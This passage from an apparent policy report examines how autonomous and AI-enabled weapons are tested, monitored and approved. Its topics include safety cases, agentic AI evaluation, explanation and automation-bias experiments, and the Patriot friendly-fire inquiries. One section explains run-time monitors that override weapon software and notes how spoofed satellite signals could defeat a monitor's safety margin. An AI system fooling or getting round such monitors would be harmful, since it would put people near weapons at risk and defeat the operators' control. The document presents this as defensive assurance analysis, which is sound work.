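The weapon must also stay the same, so strictly, a software update restarts the count of trials. The Pentagon's guidebook suggests separating critical software from the rest, so that engineers can change a map display without retesting how the weapon selects targets. This is sensible, but an update to the recogniser changes the part that most needs the 30,000 trials. Those updates may also be the most frequent in a war against an enemy who keeps changing disguises.

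Finally, someone has to notice every failure. This is easier on a test range, where testers know what they put there, than after a strike behind enemy lines, where perhaps nobody inspects the wreckage.

The guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and can test a system in trillions of scenarios. However many scenarios they run, they can't reveal a fault in a real camera that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Simulation is probably more useful for finding failures than for counting successes. Testers can use software to search for the conditions in which the weapon performs worst, then test it in those conditions on the range. The failure rate in such a search is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, because the search targets hard cases, but the failures show testers what to fix or forbid.

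### Safety cases

Because no single test can prove a system safe, engineers combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Pentagon uses the broader term "assurance case", which also covers security and performance. An assurance case consists of a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. The guidebook also tells engineers to look for and answer "defeaters", facts that would undermine the claim.

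Take a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an operator supervises it. The main claim might be that the gun is acceptably unlikely to hit anything else when the crew uses it at sea, during an alert and inside a declared danger zone. A very short version of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only at fast, low objects heading for the ship | Airliners and fishing boats do not move like this | Proofs about the code, recorded civilian radar tracks, live firings at target drones | A friendly jet returns low and fast |
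| It spares friendly aircraft | They transmit an identification code and use agreed corridors | Flights with working and broken transmitters | Battle damage silences a transmitter |
| The operator can stop it in time | A switch cuts the firing circuit without using the software | Timed drills with tired crews | Several missiles arrive together |
| The crew uses it only in the stated conditions | Orders forbid automatic mode in harbour | Logs and inspections | A captain expects an attack in harbour |

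The arguments are easy to neglect. Live firings in a calm sea, for example, don't support a claim that the system works in storms unless someone explains why waves won't interfere with the radar. The sketch also shows why a narrow defensive use is easier to justify. Speed and direction distinguish a missile from a fishing boat quite well, but there is no test that simple for a drone looking for enemy lorries in a town.

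A safety case can still mislead. The people who write it usually want the weapon approved, so they may collect evidence for their claims and spend little time on defeaters. The guidebook says it can be hard to judge how much confidence the whole case deserves, especially when parts depend on subjective judgment. An independent reviewer who tries to refute the argument would help with both problems.

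The method is harder still to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps, tools and sources of information to reach a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

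One assumption is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit and a unit that is screening the main attack. Moving the second would leave the attackers exposed an hour before they set off. A tester who put both proposals in a class called "unit moves" and tried only the first would miss the dangerous one.

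An agent with a memory can behave differently next month even if nobody has changed its code. This contradicts another assumption, that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. An early variation also affects every later step, so repeated trials are less informative and two headquarters could get different plans from identical information.

Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support broad claims about such a system, but could support narrower ones as methods mature. Testers could set out the missions the system may perform, enforce some limits in software, and measure how much its plans vary between runs. Evidence would be valid only until a set date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. These proposals seem sound. However, Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and did not test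 any. They also relied on public documents, so a classified programme may already have solved some of the problems.

### Monitors that take over

With a run-time monitor, engineers don't have to trust complicated software completely. The monitor is a simpler program that checks the complicated one as it runs and hands control to a backup controller before the weapon crosses a limit. The backup can do only a few things, such as turn round and land, so engineers can verify it much more thoroughly. The Department of Defense describes the arrangement as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same input always produces the same response. The wrapper can work with any algorithm, even if nobody understands how that algorithm reaches its decisions.

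A drone that must stay inside a square might fly at 40 metres a second and need 200 metres to turn round. If the monitor checks its position every half second, the drone travels 20 metres between checks, and the measured position may be wrong by 50 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over at least 270 metres before the edge. Engineers can test this directly, which gives a commander much firmer assurance that the drone will stay in the area than any number of successful flights by the complicated software alone. But if the enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the drone's apparent position by two kilometres, a 270-metre margin is far too small. The monitor needs another way to estimate position, or at least a way to detect the error.

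Monitors work best for limits on area, time, speed and ammunition. No comparably simple check can confirm that a vehicle is a missile launcher and not a bus. A monitor could compare the outputs of two recognisers, but then its reliability would depend on more learned software.

It may also be unclear what the safe response is. A drone can usually turn back when uncertainty is high, but if the ship's gun stops firing, a missile may hit the ship. The guidebook lists further drawbacks, including extra computing, the difficulty of defining a safety boundary that depends on many variables at once, and the need to verify the monitor itself. Still, a monitor seems well worth having on any weapon that can safely break off an engagement.

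### Lessons from self-driving cars

Militaries rarely publish the faults in their weapons, but US regulators require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), the engineer Mary Cummings uses those reports to predict how AI would fail in weapons. She divides crashes in California in 2023 into four categories. The military examples in the table are hypothetical.

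| Cause | Share of crashes | On the road | In a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and the car behind hits it | A drone attacks a shadow |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A person suddenly enters the car's path | Rescuers run towards a target |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate | A missile overlooks people beside a launcher |
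| Planning mistake | 7% | The car takes an unsafe path around a cyclist | An attack from the wrong angle damages a house |

The best-known crash in the second category happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cummings writes that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier and had sped up, and that it lost track of her once she was under it. A weapon that lost track of a civilian in this way could attack as though the area were empty.

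Cummings's most useful finding for testers is that designers had anticipated only the two smaller categories. The other two, which account for 83% of the crashes, became apparent only on real roads. She wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and share the cost, because a military that relied on simulation might never discover such faults.

The 50% figure for rear-end crashes probably includes many that were not caused by false detections, because a car hit from behind may have braked for a real obstacle, and Cummings gives a rate of around 30% for such crashes among human drivers. The shares also don't show how often self-driving cars crash per mile. Cummings rejects claims that AI drives better than people, because remote staff help every company's cars, but a car with remote help could still crash less often than an ordinary one. The argument is stronger for weapons,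 which may have to work when jamming has cut off all help.

Cummings considers generative AI unfit for weapons because it invents facts, reasons poorly about spatial relationships, makes mathematical errors and cannot check its own work. Much of her evidence comes from studies published between 2020 and 2024, on GPT-4 or older models. Newer models are far better at mathematics and many kinds of reasoning, so those studies are a poor guide to current abilities. Her argument about predictability is less affected by these improvements, because a more accurate model can still be wrong without warning, and testers need to know when it is likely to fail.

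For AI in weapons generally, Cummings prefers strict testing to a ban. She argues that a ban would be impractical because the same technology runs household devices and plans aircraft routes, and that some countries would not join it, as happened with the landmine treaty. But states could ban a particular use of software in weapons without banning the software, which weakens her first argument. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) proposes such a ban for generative AI until people can model and predict its hallucinations. She therefore supports a temporary ban where testing can't yet predict errors, and testing elsewhere. This position is reasonable, and it fits with the Pentagon's admission that its operational test manual does not yet cover generative AI.

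### The cost of delay

People who want faster approval reply that delay also causes deaths. Suppose enemy drones kill two people a month at a base, and a new defensive gun would prevent these deaths. Six more months of testing would mean 12 more deaths. If the tests had a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise make the gun shoot down an aircraft with 150 people aboard, they would prevent 7.5 deaths on average. That is fewer than 12, so by this argument the army should field the gun now. The argument is serious, and testers can't answer it by counting only accidents.

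Defense Secretary Hegseth applied similar reasoning in a memo signed on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone systems alongside the risk of using them. Officials can give interim or time-limited approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. They must use relevant test results from other parts of the government, and a service may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The Pentagon's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer in *Department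 of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety.

Sharing test results between services avoids duplicate trials, and a time-limited approval lets a base use a promising weapon while testers continue their work. Both practices are compatible with good testing. But a system that was safe in a desert may be dangerous beside an airport, so officials who reuse a result need to check that both the equipment and the surroundings match those in the original test.

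The argument for speed also depends on how likely the extra tests are to catch a fault, which testing itself helps to establish. If that chance were 10% instead of 5% in the example, the extra tests would save 15 lives and be worth the wait. Early tests are especially valuable because nobody yet knows whether the weapon has a serious fault. The argument for speed is strongest for defensive weapons that shoot at uncrewed drones when the defenders are under constant attack. It is much weaker for a weapon that seeks out vehicles among civilians, since a fault there could kill the people the testing is meant to protect.

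Speaking about weapons in general in November 2025, Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that in January he described obstacles in test and evaluation as operational risks to AI projects. Critics in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* object that the resulting strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI, not by how reliable the AI is. Accepting a known risk for speed can be sensible, but skipping tests often leaves the size of the risk unknown.

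### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The military services run most operational tests themselves, while this office oversees them and reports the results to Congress. Its independence matters because a service that has spent years developing a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass. In December 2024, the office issued the manual on testing AI.

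Less than six months later, on May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cut dangerous and said there was no evidence the Pentagon had assessed its effects.

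*Weapon Systems Testing*, published by Congress's auditor, GAO, on June 30, 2026, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff had more programmes than they could handle, some of them outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts, little more than a third of the original number.

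Some of the losses are directly relevant to autonomous weapons. Military Times reports that the reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. It also reports that staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which covers the jamming and deception that such weapons must withstand.

The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. More troublingly, in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, and its staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires of ordinary programmes. An autonomous drone on the fast track could still need the Pentagon's senior review, but the reviewers might have less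 independent evidence to judge it by.

GAO reported no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cut. This is only mildly reassuring, because the staff mainly worried about faults that nobody would document. The warnings about risk came largely from employees who had an interest in restoring their office, but the staffing and oversight figures don't depend on their opinions. Congress had ordered the office to report on the effects of the cut within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act becoming law, but the office had not done so as of May 2026.

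## Experiments and surveys on explanations and human approval

Many safeguards for autonomous weapons depend on a person who approves a target or stops an attack. Engineers can measure how fast a switch cuts the firing circuit, but the switch won't help if the officer doesn't notice that the system has labelled a bus as a missile launcher. Psychologists have run experiments on how readily people accept a machine's advice and whether explanations help them recognise bad advice.

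### What an explanation can be

Suppose software marks a vehicle in a drone's video as a missile launcher. It could explain the result to an officer in at least four ways:

- A *heat map* colours the parts of the picture that affected the result most.
- An *example* shows similar vehicles from the pictures the software learned from.
- A *stated reason* describes the evidence in words, such as "long tube on an eight-wheeled truck".
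- A *confidence figure* gives a probability, such as 93%.

One way to make a heat map is to hide one patch of the picture at a time and measure how far the software's score falls. If the score drops from 0.93 to 0.40 when a grey square hides the tube, but only to 0.91 when it hides the wheels, the tube is coloured brightly on the map. The officer learns which part of the picture the score depended on, but not why the software classified the tube as part of a launcher rather than as a sewer pipe on a lorry.

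*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One heat map of a photograph of a dog shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and another heat map of the same photograph shows the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look remarkably similar. A user who saw only the first would probably find it convincing, although it gives almost no help in telling the right answer from an absurd one.

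The other kinds of explanation can mislead too. A stated reason may come from a second program trained to describe the first program's results, so it can sound right without reflecting what the first program did. A confidence figure of 93% is accurate only if about 93 of every 100 vehicles given that figure are launchers. It can become inaccurate where launchers are rarer than they were in the tests.

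### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA began a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe an apparent trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA wanted users to learn from the explanations why a system gave a result, what it was good and bad at, and how it would behave in future.

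Eleven teams built systems using three broad strategies. Some changed neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or added a part that generated explanations. Others used models with a structure people could read from the start. The third strategy, model induction, was to experiment on an unaltered system from outside, as with the grey square, and build a simpler model of its behaviour. This works with any system, but the simpler model is only an approximation and may be wrong in the unusual cases where a user needs it. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

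The teams worked on two kinds of task. In one, an intelligence analyst decided which of the items a system had found in large amounts of video and other data deserved attention. In the other, an operator reviewed what an autonomous vehicle had done on a simulated mission and decided which jobs to give it next. Users had time to think in both tasks, so the tasks are closer to choosing targets at a headquarters than to stopping a weapon in its last seconds of flight.

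DARPA designed the evaluations well. Users worked with a system that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with the best available system that could not produce explanations. The last comparison matters because making a system explainable might make it less accurate. Evaluators measured whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did the task better, and trusted the system when they should. Results on these measures can differ, since a user may like an explanation and still make worse decisions with it.

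One comparison of four combinations of explanations found that some had strengths but none was best overall. Studies in DARPA's programme suggested that explanations are especially helpful when the AI is wrong, which is when an officer most needs help. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page lists a library of software tools as the planned final product, and the programme ended in 2021. Large language models have since become common, and they can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. This makes stated reasons much easier to produce, but no more likely to be the real cause of the recommendation.

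### Better decisions, fewer caught errors

Across civilian experiments with several thousand participants, people made better decisions with explained AI advice than on their own, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. The reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the type of explanation made no clear difference.

An average gain can also hide a loss. Suppose software gives an officer 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and the officer accepts or rejects each one. The figures below are invented.

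| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **Correct decisions, out of 100** | **77** | **89** |

The explanations raise the officer's accuracy from 77% to 89% because the officer stops rejecting good advice. But the officer now catches one error instead of five, and so approves four more wrong targets, which endangers the people near them. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a success. Experiments on human approval therefore need to report how often people reject wrong advice separately from how often they accept right advice.

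*C-XAI*, a 2021 thesis on designing explanations, reports that users on average fail to match their trust to a system's reliability even when it explains its recommendations. They still follow wrong recommendations and reject correct ones, partly because they read explanations selectively. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) notes that most studies have examined explanations of which features mattered, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking may decide differently from people who don't. A design that works for one analyst could therefore fail with another. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, want users to be able to test an explanation. For the missile launcher, an officer could hide the tube and see whether the software changed its answer. This seems a better check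 than reading an explanation, but it takes time.

Working with flawed software may also change how people judge without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers classified images with help from an AI that made a consistent error. They accepted its advice even when it was noticeably wrong. In the last of three experiments, they kept making the same error after the AI was removed, with no decline over time, and extended it to ambiguous images. An analyst who has approved a system's targets for months may likewise have learned its mistakes, and would then be less likely than a newcomer to catch them.

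### Volunteers and a robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. Each volunteer saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether the volunteer was right, and nobody told the volunteers whether their answers were correct.

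To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The first experiment used students in a laboratory, and the second used American adults online.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
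| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers did worse than chance. Accuracy fell less over all 12 rounds, because people kept their answers when the robot agreed. The overall drop was roughly 9 percentage points among the students and 12 among the online volunteers.

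The adviser's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid on a screen and in 65.1% of those with a machine that gave its advice in a text box. The lower figure is more relevant to military software, which looks much more like the text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and argue that people might have realized that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty, especially since it had told them it could make mistakes. This is a little harsh on the volunteers. The robot had also told them it was programmed to process this kind of image, and the average volunteer was only about 55% confident in a first answer. It makes sense to switch if you believe an adviser is more accurate than you are. The volunteers also had little chance to find out in 12 rounds whether the robot was more accurate. Even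 a robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the volunteers', would disagree with a typical volunteer in at least half the rounds in about one in six sessions.

The main information the volunteers lacked was a measured error rate for the robot, and they guessed generously at its ability. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85. When the robot happened to agree with them, volunteers who kept their answer also became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement carried no information. A commander who hears that the analyst and the software both identified a launcher may therefore be getting only one independent opinion.

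Volunteers were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians, so people may resist mistaken advice to attack somewhat more than mistaken advice to hold fire. As a safeguard, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice. Their volunteers had recorded an answer before the robot gave its own, so this deliberation would need to involve more than a quick first answer.

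### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had a far larger sample, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the American directive.) Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training.

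People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate isn't comparable with the 58% and 67% for the robot, which count only disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results were consistent with this. The estimated chance that participants would change their answer on an AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The study gives some support to teaching operators how AI fails, and suggests that a short introductory course could increase overreliance.

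The evidence on experts is thinner, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also warns that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. It examines cases involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences, and recommends changing training, design and working procedures together.

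A more basic problem with reading the switching rate as a measure of bias is that respondents did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 out of five right even without time pressure. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The switching rate also counts every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so it can show who relies on AI but not, by itself, who relies on it too much.

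The finding about testing may matter more for weapons. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still being tested, raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points. If operators respond so weakly to a general assurance, an army can't expect them to be properly cautious with a system just because it is labeled immature in a manual. A specific figure, such as the share of the system's alarms that proved false in similar terrain, might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

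### Cadets with an adviser for three months

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a military setting than studies of students and online volunteers. Its participants were 62 American cadets with an average age of 19. For three months they ran simulated command exercises with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

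The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After the cadets made a first choice, their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and they made a final choice.

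The first piece of advice changed the choices of 30 of the 62 cadets (48%). These were 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, almost the same share. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original choice.

The similar results for the robot and the human suggest that people defer to human advice as well as to machines, although with groups this small the true shares could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they were asked again. The dilemma also has no agreed answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. Even so, the cadets' choices moved easily on the kind of question that proportionality raises. Software that always presents one side of that question could shift many decisions even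 if all its facts were correct.

None of these volunteers was under fire. Exhaustion and fear might make a crew accept advice more readily than a student does, while training, standing orders and the prospect of an investigation might make it more careful. A crew also learns from colleagues which of a system's alarms to ignore, whereas the volunteers paired with the robot never learned whether it had been right. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often officers would approve a wrong target. The experiments do show that involving a person in a decision does not guarantee an independent check. Anyone who claims that military training solves the problem should test trained crews on realistic targets.

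A Perry World House essay, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on the technology, rather than from the technology itself. This puts too much of the blame on users. A wrong strike requires both a bad recommendation and a person who accepts it, and engineers may find it easier to reduce bad recommendations than to retrain everyone who might accept one.

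### What people say they value

Horowitz and Kahn also asked their respondents what they thought of AI. About 73% agreed that it has many potential benefits, 62% found it exciting, and 46% thought it was, on balance, more accurate than humans. But 43% called it dangerous, 39% believed that organisations use it unethically, and 36% found it sinister. Many respondents evidently held both kinds of view. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether the public would accept a weapon that selects its own targets, or which safeguards people would want first.

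The cadets' written explanations come closer to showing which criteria people use. The cadets appealed to outcomes, duties of protection, trust in their teammate and personal values. On their first choice, 61% picked one of the three compromise options, and the rest split almost evenly between the two extremes. One written recommendation then led almost half of the cadets to change their choice. A survey that asks only once how to weigh soldiers against civilians may therefore record opinions that a later briefing would change.

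Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 experienced practitioners about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI in military, intelligence and other security work. Practitioners know which safeguards are practical and which a busy headquarters would ignore. But a questionnaire can only record what they expect to happen. An officer may sincerely rate human judgment as the most important criterion and still approve a wrong target within ten seconds. Opinion surveys are therefore useful for deciding what a framework should protect, but experiments are better for testing whether the framework protects it.

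### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Official rules call for explanations, even though they may do little for the person using the system. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues for three reasons that explanations have limited value in military use.

Many autonomous weapons, such as radar-seeking missiles and missile-defence guns, contain no AI. Their crews need to know when the weapons work, but don't need to be able to explain each engagement. Some other systems use opaque AI but are unlikely to make serious targeting mistakes. Wood's example is software that flies a fighter aircraft in close combat with other fighters.

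That leaves opaque systems that could make serious mistakes. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the attack. Reading them beforehand wouldn't help either, because a list of everything the weapon might meet, from every angle and in every light, would be too long to use. If an operator supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read or require training as a computer scientist to understand.

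Finally, Wood argues that explanations could do harm. Commanders might treat them as a formality, or assume that anyone who can read an explanation can operate the system. Wood prefers dedicated handlers who train with one system, or a few linked ones, as a soldier trains with a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind but learns when it will misbehave. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in the family dog, and doubts that any written description would let a stranger do the same.

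Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is a good test of this argument. It examines how predictable and understandable a military AI system needs to be in a given use. In a passage that Wood quotes, a very reliable drone maps a network of tunnels, but its operators can't know exactly what it will do because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that we should ask what the drone will do in a given situation.

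This answers the tunnel example, and it works for a Harpy, which attacks if it detects a matching signal. It works less well for software that learned to recognise launchers from pictures, because nobody can list all the pictures it would accept. Experience helps only with situations the handler has already met. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. A handler who worked with it all winter would have trusted it, and would have been misled in spring once the snow had gone. A heat map that highlighted the snow would have revealed the problem on the first day.

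Wood could answer that engineers should have looked at that heat map and told the handler never to use the system without snow. That seems right, and Wood does say explanations are valuable for design and for finding faults. But then someone has to understand the system before anyone uses it, and the commander has to receive the resulting limits on its use.

The comparison with a dog is also imperfect because a dog changes slowly, while a software update can change a recogniser overnight and make much of a handler's experience useless. A force that fields thousands of cheap drones also can't give each one a handler who knows how it behaves.

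Article 36, the campaign group, seems to take the opposite position, since it wants to prohibit weapons that their operators cannot effectively understand. But it gives the example of a commander needing to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile. A commander can learn that from good testing and training, without an explanation for each target, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They would still disagree about an opaque weapon with an excellent test record. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) discusses the legal question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

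### Operators, testers and investigators

Part of the dispute comes from using the word "transparency" for several needs. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, notes that the term covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and that people use it in different ways. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, appropriate levels of predictability and understandability matter throughout a system's life. It helps to ask who needs to understand the system and when.

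| Who | Time available | What they need to find out | What would help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds or minutes | Should I stop this attack? | The original picture, the error rate in similar surroundings, a warning when the scene is unlike the tests | A convincing reason for a wrong result |
| Tester | Weeks or months | What does the software rely on, and where will it fail? | Heat maps of thousands of pictures, trials with one detail changed | An approximate model that misses the real cause |
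| Investigator | Weeks or months after a strike | Why did the weapon attack this object? | Stored sensor data, settings, software version and a record of what people saw and did | A reason made up afterwards that happens to fit |

The case for explanations is strongest for testers, who have time, can compare many results, and can check an explanation by changing the scene and running the software again. For example, if heat maps indicate that a recogniser relies on desert sand to identify launchers, testers can photograph the same launchers on grass.

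For operators, screen design may matter more than the explanation. UNIDIR (2022) describes human–machine interfaces as the physical link between operators and an autonomous weapon, and therefore as critical to human control. A screen that shows the software's answer in large letters and the original picture in a corner encourages operators to approve the answer, while one that shows the picture first and flags results unlike anything in the tests gives them at least some reason to look. The experiments suggest that an army could measure this directly by inserting known errors into the recommendations its crews see in training and counting how many they reject, for each screen design and shift length.

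Investigators need traceability more than explanation. Suppose a drone hits a bus that its software mistook for a launcher. If the drone stored the image the software used, engineers can run it through the same version of the software, changing one detail at a time, to find out what caused the mistake. They also need to know what the operator saw and for how long, because a fault in the recogniser and a three-second approval require different remedies. A munition usually destroys its own memory along with the target, so the evidence survives only if the weapon transmitted it before impact, which jamming may prevent.

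## Records of weapons and targeting systems in use

Accident inquiries into air-defence systems have reconstructed some crews' decisions minute by minute. Most of these systems run on fixed rules, not modern AI, but their crews, like an officer using image-recognition software, must decide whether to trust a machine that has labelled something a threat.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

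Patriot is an American system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and launches missiles at them. The crew sees the results of the computers' analysis as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's pattern for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed a missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. They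 had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The British inquiry blamed several things at once:

- The software's pattern was very broad, because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned its crew.
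- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. According to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, US Central Command gave a narrower account, blaming the faulty transponder and saying the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, but only the British inquiry faulted the procedures themselves.

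On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed this case and an earlier one, and found that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't include how long the second crew had to decide.

The board identified three main shortfalls. The identification system performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. Software that mistook only one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

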